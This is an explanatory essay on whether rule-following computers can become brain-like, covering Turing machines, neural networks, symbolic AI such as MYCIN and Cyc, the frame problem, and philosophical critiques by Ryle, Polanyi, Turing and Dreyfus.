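# Rule-following computers and living brains: how they differ, and how far off brain-like machines are

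## What following a rule means, and what counts as brain-like

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things that require thought when people do them. The field got its name in 1956, and for most of its history critics have said that it misunderstands the brain. They argue, roughly, that computers follow rules and brains do not run on rules and logic, so an artificial brain is not close. The science writer John Horgan made a version of this argument around 2010 in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* He wrote that neuroscientists cannot mimic a brain because they do not know how brains work or encode information, and so cannot decide what a simulation must include. More recently, ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* cited the brain's complexity to argue against the idea that machines are about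 to match human intelligence across the board.

The dispute is about the ability to think, which here means solving problems, learning, using language and acting sensibly in situations that nobody planned for. Whether a machine could be conscious, in the sense of feeling anything, is a separate question. "Follow rules" and "artificial brain" each have more than one meaning, and the argument is much stronger with some meanings than with others.

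### Computation, algorithms and programs

A computation is a process that turns one arrangement of symbols into another by definite steps. An algorithm is the recipe for those steps, and a program is an algorithm in a form a machine can carry out. In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2015) describes the familiar picture as calculating one thing, calculating another, then comparing the two results.

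The standard minimal model of rule-following is the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a limited set of numbered states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine*, the state, the symbol under the head and a table of instructions together determine everything the machine does next. The five instructions below add two numbers written as rows of 1s with a single 0 between them.

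| State | Symbol read | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | right | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | left | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | left | stop |

Suppose the tape holds 110111, for two and three, with 0s on either side, and the head starts in State 1 at the leftmost 1. The head moves right past the first two 1s, changes the 0 between the numbers to a 1, continues to the end of the row, then steps back and changes the last 1 to a 0. The tape now holds 11111, which is five. No step requires insight, and a person with a pencil could do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the machine as more like a program than hardware, since many different physical devices could carry out the same table.

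Critics have this kind of machine in mind. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a classic attack on AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it a "rule-obeying mechanism", a phrase he took from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

### Two senses of following a rule

An explicit rule is an instruction that a system stores, reads and applies. A clerk follows one when he looks up a case in a manual and carries out the instruction he finds there. A tax program works the same way. It contains a line that taxes income above a certain threshold at 20 percent, and the computer reads that line and applies it. If a programmer changes 20 to 25, the tax bills go up. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka finds a similar requirement in Wittgenstein, that real rule-following needs a physical expression of the rule that plays a part in the process.

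A planet, by contrast, does not solve the differential equations that astronomers use to describe its orbit, and it contains no copy of them that anyone could edit. Its motion is rule-describable behaviour, meaning behaviour that fits a rule whether or not the rule is stored anywhere in the system. Dreyfus's other example is a cyclist, who keeps his balance by moving along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. At twice the speed, the curves are four times gentler. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and Dreyfus saw no reason to suppose that they follow it unconsciously. He argued that it describes what a successful rider achieves but explains nothing about what goes on in the rider's brain.

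Some cases are hard to classify. A small child who says "goed" instead of "went" is behaving as the rule "add -ed for the past" would predict, and probably did not copy the word from an adult. The match between the word and the rule cannot establish that the child has the rule stored somewhere, any more than it can for the planet. Psychologists have argued about this case for decades.

"Brains do not follow rules" can therefore mean two things. It may mean that most thinking does not consist of looking up stored instructions, though people sometimes do this, as in long division or cooking from a recipe. Or it may mean that no rules could describe what people do. The second claim is much stronger, and Turing had already replied in 1950 that nobody can rule out complete laws of behaviour. Dreyfus accepted that the nervous system obeys physics and chemistry, but he denied that such laws supply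 rules for meaningful human action that a programmer could use.

### Neurons and artificial neural networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own, usually as a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

A synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects another. At most synapses, a spike releases chemicals into a narrow gap, and these make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses and learns largely by adjusting them.

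An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another, and training, not a programmer, determines their values. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1, it passes on 4. If the second weight is −1 instead, the total is −2, so it passes on 0.

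The idea of artificial neural networks has its roots in logic, although people now often contrast the two. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed how networks of these cells could work with true and false statements. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that this is "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. Tomaso Poggio, a founder of computational neuroscience, calls artificial neurons "caricatures" of living ones. An artificial network is usually a set of calculations that an ordinary chip carries out, not a physical web of connections.

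### The same machine at two levels

A digital computer running a neural network follows explicit rules from beginning to end. They are rules for doing arithmetic, though, and the task itself appears nowhere among them. A program small enough to read at one sitting makes this plain. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt* (2026), presents 200 lines of code that train and run a tiny relative of the large language models behind chatbots. (A large language model is a large artificial neural network trained first to predict text, then usually trained further on tasks and feedback.)

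Karpathy's text is a list of about 32,000 first names. The program gives a number to each of the 26 letters and to a marker for where a name starts or stops, which makes 27 symbols. The network has 4,192 weights, all of them small random numbers at first. Training then repeats one cycle 1,000 times:

1. The program takes a name, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next.
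2. The program works out a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the symbol that really came next. The penalty is zero if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.
3. Backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, goes backwards through all the sums and products to find how much each weight contributed to the average penalty.
4. The program nudges every weight in the direction that should lower the penalty.

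Blind guessing among 27 symbols gives a penalty of about 3.3, the natural logarithm of 27. Training lowers the penalty to about 2.37, which is like giving the right symbol a 1 in 11 chance instead of 1 in 27. This modest improvement is enough for the network to produce invented names such as "karia", "vialan" and "alerin".

These look like names because the network has picked up regularities in the list, for instance that "q" and "u" tend to go together and that three consonants in a row are rare. Anyone could write those regularities down as rules, but nobody did. Karpathy's source code contains additions, multiplications, powers, logarithms and the like, and no line about consonants. In Karpathy's words, the model "doesn't learn explicit rules". It learns probabilities for the next symbol, and the regularities show up in those. If someone swaps the list for a file of city names or short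 poems, the model will learn to produce those with the rest of the code unchanged, whereas moving a tax program to a new subject requires someone to write new rules.

A machine can follow explicit rules in its arithmetic while its performance of a task is only rule-describable. This is also true of large systems. A commercial chatbot has hundreds of billions of weights, trains on trillions of pieces of text and is then trained further on conversations and feedback, but Karpathy regards its core algorithm as the same as a small system's. Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that Karpathy's earlier project of that name fits a complete ChatGPT-style system, including the training and the web page, into about 8,000 lines of code.

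A company can put a written instruction, such as a limit on refunds, into the text that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The instruction is something like the clerk's manual, but nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that the chatbot will follow it, whereas Turing's machine can only do what its table specifies. Training may also build something inside the weights that functions as a rule, even if nobody wrote one. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

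Still, because of this difference of levels, the critics cannot conclude from the fact that computers follow rules that they can do only tasks for which somebody has written the rules. The older critics mostly had a narrower target, symbolic AI, which consists of stored symbols and hand-written rules for manipulating them. In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described an early split between researchers who used computers to manipulate mental symbols and others who used them to model the brain. Hubert Dreyfus had already allowed in 1972 that a neural net might conceivably manage the kind of pattern recognition involved in hearing a melody. Marcus similarly points out that neuroscientists who reject the comparison between brains and computers usually have in mind a machine that loads a program and runs it one step at a time, though there are many other ways to build a computer.

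This removes one reason to think a computer could never do what a brain does, but it doesn't make a neural network resemble a brain.

### Three goals under one name

"Brain-like computing" can mean copying a brain, building hardware that works like one, or building a machine that can think about anything a person can.

The full form of the first goal is whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as it would. The computer would have rules for how neurons or molecules behave, but none for how to hold a conversation. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus grants that a digital machine could in principle simulate the nervous system as a physical object, but he doubts that anyone could do it in practice. He cites a calculation by H. J. Bremermann that no system can process more than about 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram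 of its mass. That is a weak objection unless the copy has to follow the brain's physics in extreme detail. Horgan estimates that the brain performs at least 10^15 operations per second, assuming that each synapse handles one spike per second and nothing else matters. That is far below Bremermann's limit. Horgan raises a more serious worry, that the brain may also process information at levels above and below neurons and synapses, in which case nobody yet knows which operations to count.

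Neuromorphic hardware means chips designed to work like neurons in some respects, for instance by computing only when a spike arrives. Much of their appeal is the potential to save energy, because a brain runs on about 20 watts. Such a chip can be a success even if the most advanced thing it does is recognise a spoken word.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, although researchers define it differently. It need not involve biology. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are not re-creating human biology but "discovering new routes to intelligence". Marcus draws a comparison with aeroplanes, which do not fly as birds do but depend on the same lift and drag.

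Progress towards one of these goals may not bring the others any closer. An efficient chip does not show how a mouse's brain is wired, and a complete map of a fly's brain would not produce a machine that can do accounts. A setback for one goal is not necessarily a setback for the others either. Horgan begins with two brain simulations that could not reproduce even simple operations of a waking brain, and ends with the failed predictions of Minsky and Herbert Simon, who are best known for writing programs rather than for copying brains. The poor state of brain simulation is good evidence about copying brains, but much weaker evidence about what other kinds of program can do.

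A working emulation of a human brain would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), since the person it copied could think, but AGI could also arrive without emulation. If some mental ability turned out to require a feature of living neurons, biology would set limits on AGI too. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, said in 2025 that adding biological detail would play a huge role in enabling artificial networks to reason as brains do. Whether he is right depends on how well networks can reason without that detail.

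## How programs reason from written rules, and where this fails

Symbolic AI, the older critics' main target, dominated artificial intelligence from the late 1950s into the 1980s. A symbolic program stores facts and if-then rules. A matcher compares the two to find which rules apply, and a search procedure chooses among the possible next steps. These programs could perform as well as specialists in a narrow field, but researchers had trouble extending them to broader ones.

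### Searching through possible steps

An old puzzle shows how the parts fit together. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two people, and the cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy writes each situation as three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000.

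The rules specify which loads the boat can take. One might read "if the boat, a missionary and a cannibal are on this bank, send both across", which turns 331 into 220. At the start the matcher finds five possible loads, two of which would leave missionaries outnumbered. The search procedure tries one of the other three, checks which loads are possible next, and backs up whenever it reaches a dead end. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. Since only 32 combinations of digits exist, a computer can try them all.

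Most interesting problems have too many possibilities for a program to check them all. A chess program can easily test whether a position is checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that goes straight to the winning moves, and there are far too many positions to search. The program therefore needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which steps look promising.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist along these lines in 1956. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous textbook of logic, by working backwards from each theorem towards axioms and earlier results. A few years later, their General Problem Solver separated the method of solving problems from the subject matter. It compared the present situation with the goal, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and made removing any obstacle to that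 action a new goal. A father who wants to get his son to nursery school reasons like this when he thinks of the car, remembers that the battery is flat, and rings a garage. Many of the program's basic mechanisms came from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, turned this way of working into a general claim about intelligence. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into larger expressions and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if it allows the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate the system's own processes, which the system can carry out much as a clerk follows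 an instruction in a manual.

Their hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that it can match the scope of human action, behaving in ways that suit its goals and adapt to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

"Sufficient" commits them to the view that any large enough physical symbol system could show general intelligence if organised in the right way, without any ingredient peculiar to living tissue. This is hard to refute, because when one program fails, a better-organised one might still succeed. "Necessary" is riskier. It means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. That includes people, so it is a claim about how humans think, and a single counterexample would refute it.

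Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical one that could be false. They cited twenty years of programs that could play games, schedule work or handle some language as evidence for sufficiency. Their evidence for necessity was the success of symbolic models of human problem solving and the lack of any rival theory in comparable detail. The lack of a rival was always weak evidence, since one could turn up later.

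Newell and Simon insisted that their hypothesis was a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems, much stronger than the claim that a universal computer could be intelligent. If a neural network reasons well and nothing inside it works like their designating symbols, that counts against the hypothesis. Defending it by pointing out that neural networks run on ordinary, symbol-manipulating computers makes the claim nearly empty.

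### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It was an expert system, a program meant to hold the knowledge of a specialist in one field. A laboratory can take days to identify a microbe, so doctors often have to choose antibiotics before the result arrives.

van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, describes how the program stored each fact with a certainty factor between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). One entry might give 0.8 to the idea that a microbe is *Pseudomonas* and another might give 0.15 to *E. coli*. The program's rules, about 500 in the end, look like this one:

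- If the microbe is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen,
- then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN worked backwards from what it needed to establish. To identify a microbe, it retrieved all its rules for inferring identity and checked their conditions. If it lacked a fact, finding that fact became a new goal, which brought in further rules. When no rule could supply the answer, the program prompted the doctor for it. The doctor could type WHY to see the explicit rule that had led to the question.

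The conditions of a rule are often uncertain themselves. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives the example of a microbe that is certainly gram-negative (1.0), probably a rod (0.8) and perhaps dependent on oxygen (0.6). MYCIN multiplies the lowest of these values, 0.6, by the certainty of the rule. If the rule has a certainty of 0.8, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.48.

Now suppose that two rules support the same diagnosis, one with certainty 0.6 and the other with 0.5. MYCIN combines them as

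0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

The rule with certainty 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4 to complete certainty, and the other rule, with certainty 0.5, closes half of that gap, raising the belief to 0.8. The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) is also 0.8, as the teaching note *Summary of CF Computations* points out. Further support can raise the figure closer to 1 but never past it.

The formula is convenient because each rule can stand alone, but if both rules depend on the same underlying sign, MYCIN counts the evidence twice. Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the method's limits in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended belief networks, which are based on probability theory, to avoid many of them.

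### How MYCIN compared with specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, reported a blinded test in 1979. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The human participants could use textbooks and had no time limit. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten recommendations per case.

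Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the recommendations. They did not know who had made each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable microbe, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
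| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is good evidence that the program matched the specialists at this task, but weak evidence that it was better. Yu and colleagues also acknowledged that ten cases is a small number. Still, the program did well where people made mistakes. Five of the human prescribers missed a case of tuberculous meningitis. One subtle clue was that the patient had had a headache for a week before coming to hospital. Yu and colleagues noted that a rare disease stays in a program once somebody has entered it.

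So a program that follows written rules can perform at expert level in a narrow field, at least when people supply the facts. But MYCIN never went into routine use.

### Getting rules out of experts

Writing the rules was slow work. A specialist explained a piece of medical knowledge in English, and a programmer turned it into code. Van Melle reports that the simple format sometimes did not suit the complexity of medical decisions, although some of the experts felt the exercise made their own decisions more consistent.

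In one of Shortliffe's examples, a specialist said he would ask about a certain kind of skin lesion only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*, and that finding the lesion would then strengthen his suspicion. This habit is sensible and easy to explain to a colleague, but in MYCIN it produced a rule that needed the microbe's identity in order to work out the microbe's identity, so the program would have looped endlessly. The programmers had to add a procedure that held such rules back until all the ordinary ones had run.

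The rules also go out of date. Scientists worked out the cause of Legionnaires' disease after MYCIN was finished, so someone would have had to add rules for the new bacterium by hand.

### Exceptions without end

Writing rules for everyday life is even harder, because almost every rule has exceptions and nobody can list them all. McCarthy imagines giving the river puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one either. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the person suggests a helicopter. When McCarthy finally explains the solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or have no oars.

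McCarthy called this the qualification problem. A complete rule for crossing a river by rowing boat would have to require that the oars are present, that they are unbroken, that they fit the rowlocks, and so on without limit. Classical logic makes the problem worse because a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. If "the boat will get across" follows from ten facts, it still follows from the same ten facts plus "the boat has a hole in it". The programmer therefore has to write every exception into the rule beforehand.

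McCarthy proposed circumscription to fix this problem. It lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has, and withdraw its conclusion if someone adds a fact about a leak. People reason somewhat like this, but McCarthy noted that the correctness of the conclusion depends on having taken all the relevant facts into account.

### The frame problem

A program that plans actions also has to work out what each action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house and two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. It should be blue and in the garden, but the two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because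 neither excludes the possibility that moving an object also changes its colour.

The obvious remedy is to add a rule that moving an object does not change its colour, and another that painting it does not change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra rules. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 100,000 of them, most as trivial as "opening the fridge does not change the date".

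Researchers instead wanted a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. This was surprisingly hard to state in logic. In one test case, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. Some early versions of the rule allowed the conclusion that the gun had unloaded itself during the wait and the victim survived. Better versions followed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

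The broader problem is deciding what is relevant. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it should update its record of where the cup is, and of where any spoon in the cup is, but it should not reconsider the room temperature. A robot with millions of stored facts cannot check them all every time it moves. It could use rules about which facts matter, but that depends on the context. It matters that the cup is ready to fill if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf is bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. The robot would need further rules to identify the context, and Dreyfus thought this led to an infinite regress.

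One reply is that people overlook things too, so a machine needs only to be right often enough. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this doesn't explain when a machine should stop considering what might be relevant, a difficulty he compared to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The dispute is over whether a finite set of rules can pick out what is relevant in situations the programmers did not foresee. Symbolic programs succeeded in areas like chess, where someone had settled beforehand what could be relevant.

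### Brittleness and weak perception

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not detect their own limitations. In his example, if a doctor told MYCIN, a medical expert system, that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of diarrhoea long before then.

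This failure can happen even if every rule is correct. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death, so it could not represent the fact that the treatment would come too late. A doctor would notice this immediately. McCarthy thought the program did reasonably well without common sense as long as the person using it had common sense.

MYCIN also relied on its user to examine the slide. Its rule for *Bacteroides* first requires a rod-shaped, gram-negative microbe, and a person at a microscope had to decide that the smudge on the slide was a rod. Writing a rule for that decision is much harder than writing the medical rule. Even a small picture of 100 by 100 dots is a list of 10,000 brightness values, and nearly all of them change if the slide turns a little or the lamp dims. The rule would have to work despite all such changes without classifying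 a scratch as a microbe.

A rule-based system can apply its rules only after something has turned the world into symbols, and hand-written rules were bad at doing that. Many early programs avoided the difficulty. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from around 1970, could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks and rearrange them on request, but the blocks existed only in the computer's memory. Other programs did interpret camera images, but they worked best with simple objects in controlled conditions.

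### Cyc

If brittleness comes from a lack of common sense, one answer is to write the common sense down. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to do this, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff entered facts too obvious to appear in encyclopedias, such as that people who die stay dead, or that nobody can be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough background knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

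An early estimate for the Cyc project was about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's 2025 obituary for the project gives totals of about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. The staff also had to divide the knowledge into separate contexts so that statements such as "vampires do not exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" would not contradict each other.

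In their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville recount a well-known case in which Cyc misread a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and his razor as one object, so it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Another rule could fix this, but there would always be more cases like it.

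Lenat's company, Cycorp, found paying customers for Cyc, which could draw long chains of conclusions and show the reasons for each. But Cyc never became a general reasoner, and it never learned to read well enough to replace the people typing in facts. This does not refute Newell and Simon's claim of sufficiency, since someone might organise the knowledge better. But the project ran for almost four decades under Lenat and overshot its early estimates many times over, and that record makes it hard to believe that writing out common sense by hand is a practical route to general intelligence.

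### Where explicit rules still do the work

Explicit rules remain essential wherever people have designed the subject matter themselves, because the facts are already symbols and the list of rules can be complete. A bank's database always rejects a new account whose number is already in use. A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, applies the fixed grammar of a programming language. If it got one line in a thousand wrong, it would be useless for large programs. The software that trains neural networks also depends on compilers.

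Proof checkers are the purest case of reasoning from written rules. A checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof, whether found by a mathematician or an AI system, only if every step follows from the axioms by one of a small number of rules. The checker doesn't have to judge which steps are promising, because whoever wrote the proof has already found the steps that lead to the result.

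## The argument that human skill cannot be written down as rules

The people who wrote rules for MYCIN and Cyc worked slowly and kept finding exceptions. They may have needed more time. Several philosophers had a different explanation, which some gave before any such program existed. They held that most human skill doesn't consist of rules, so an expert has no list of rules to give.

### The regress of rules

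The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle set out the basic argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the idea that to act intelligently is always to consult a rule and then apply it, as if a chef had to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first consults a rule and applies it.
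2. Consulting and applying a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chef can choose the wrong recipe, or misjudge what "simmer until tender" requires.
3. So the chef must first consult another rule, about which recipes to choose and how to apply them.
4. He can apply that rule well or badly too, so he needs a third, and he never reaches the stove.

Chefs do cook, so the assumption in step 1 is false. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain statements are true.

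Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. He has taken the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on", which fits every example he has seen. The teacher can explain the instruction with a further rule, but the pupil can misread that too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that people show this grasp in what they do.

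The regress is only a problem for something that has to understand a rule before acting on it. A computer doesn't, because engineers build the processor so that the pattern for "add" causes an addition, with no further rules for interpreting the pattern. Jerry Fodor defended rules in the mind in a similar way in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). He imagined a little man in the head who looks up how to tie a shoelace and finds a list of simpler steps, which break down in turn into operations that the nervous system just performs. The regress argument therefore shows that some of what people do must rest on something other than consulting rules, but it doesn't show how much. A skill could still consist of thousands of stored instructions, carried out by basic operations that need no instructions themselves.

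### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot put into words. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others, but they can't say how they do it.

Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feel of the handle without attending to it. A pianist who starts to think about her fingers may stumble. Such details guide the action as long as the person is attending to something else, so it is hard to report them without disturbing the skill. The example of the cyclist who keeps his balance without knowing the formula is also Polanyi's.

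One objection is that people may follow rules they cannot state. English speakers add an "s" sound to make "cats", a "z" sound to make "dogs" and a whole syllable to make "buses". The choice depends on the last sound of the word. Speakers apply the pattern without hesitation to words they have never heard, but few could explain it. Being unable to explain a rule is weak evidence that a speaker has none, though the pattern doesn't show that the speaker has one stored either, as with the child who says "goed". To settle the question, researchers need evidence about what happens inside the speaker.

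If experts cannot say what they know, as Polanyi observed, interviewing them is a poor way to get their knowledge into a program, whether or not that knowledge could be written down as rules.

### Turing on traffic lights

Turing (1950) discussed a version of this argument, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour, as one of nine objections to thinking machines. In his example, a driver has one rule to stop at a red light and another to go at a green one. If a fault makes both lights appear together, he may decide it is safest to stop, but that decision could cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct to cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

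The objection continues that a person with a complete set of such rules would be no better than a machine, but nobody has a complete set, so people cannot be machines. This is bad logic, like arguing that cats are not animals because all dogs are animals and cats are not dogs.

Turing suspected that the argument confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. By rules of conduct he meant precepts such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can be aware of and act on. By laws of behaviour he meant laws of nature as they apply to the human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument is more logical if it is about laws of behaviour, because anything governed by a complete set of them is a machine of some sort, and any such machine is governed by such laws. But it then depends on the premise that people lack such laws, which there is no reason to accept. Only scientific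 observation could find the laws, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which scientists could say that they had searched enough.

Turing backed this up with a small program on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and, given one sixteen-digit number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a new number. The program followed its instructions exactly, yet an observer would have found no pattern. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that no laws govern people because people are unpredictable. It doesn't show that the laws governing people would fit into a computer that anyone could build.

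Turing also saw that programming a mind by hand would take too long. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation might need about a billion binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it.

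### Dreyfus's report for RAND

The fullest attack on rule-based AI came from Hubert Dreyfus. RAND, an American research organisation, recruited him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to assess Newell and Simon's research (Brey, 2001). In the resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared them to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold from lead. He argued that early success with easy problems need not be a first step towards solving hard ones.

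Much of Dreyfus's evidence came from Newell and Simon's own transcripts of people thinking aloud. In one, a chess player first notices that his opponent's rook is undefended. He then works through possible moves, and finds that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with the queen and win the rook. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out", and he accepted that a computer could do the counting out. Newell and his colleagues estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every possibility. Dreyfus thought the player was only dimly aware of cues from all over the board, which together made one area look promising.

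Simon's side could reply that the player had searched unconsciously, using good heuristics. Dreyfus asked why, if this unconscious search is fast and accurate, it doesn't continue until the best move comes to mind. If it is inaccurate, he saw no advantage in switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. These are reasonable objections, but they don't rule out unconscious computation. A quick, rough process could pick out an interesting area and leave the details to a slower process that works quite differently. That would support Dreyfus's view that chess involves more than one kind of thinking, but it wouldn't show that a computer could perform only one of them.

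Dreyfus found a similar difficulty in language. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, had considered the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story where little John finds the toy box he was looking for. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, since the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that speakers make their meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean pressed up close when said to a child in a crowd, and a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

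Bar-Hillel's claim about imaginable programs was wrong. Trained language models now routinely handle such sentences, though nobody wrote them a rule about the size of pens. His more careful remark, which Dreyfus also quotes, has held up better. He did not believe that machines without a sophisticated ability to learn would ever translate well consistently.

A program that bets on horses could consider each horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. If the program examined every such possibility, it would never finish. If it ignored them, Dreyfus argued, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. This is the problem of relevance again. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, since most gamblers don't know about such things either. Dreyfus accepted that a program using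 only the standard facts might beat the average handicapper.

### The chess match

Dreyfus wrote in 1965, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He reported with some relish that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Dreyfus's opponents were delighted. He protested that he had never said a computer could not play chess, and the sentence about amateur chess was about the programs of the day. But his report also put chess among the activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and it predicted that there would always be games that only people could win.

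One defeat of an amateur could not refute that prediction, but later programs made it look very poor. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined around 200 million positions a second, relying on counting out to an extent no person could. Dreyfus was wrong about what a machine needs to win at chess, though he may well have been right about how people play it.

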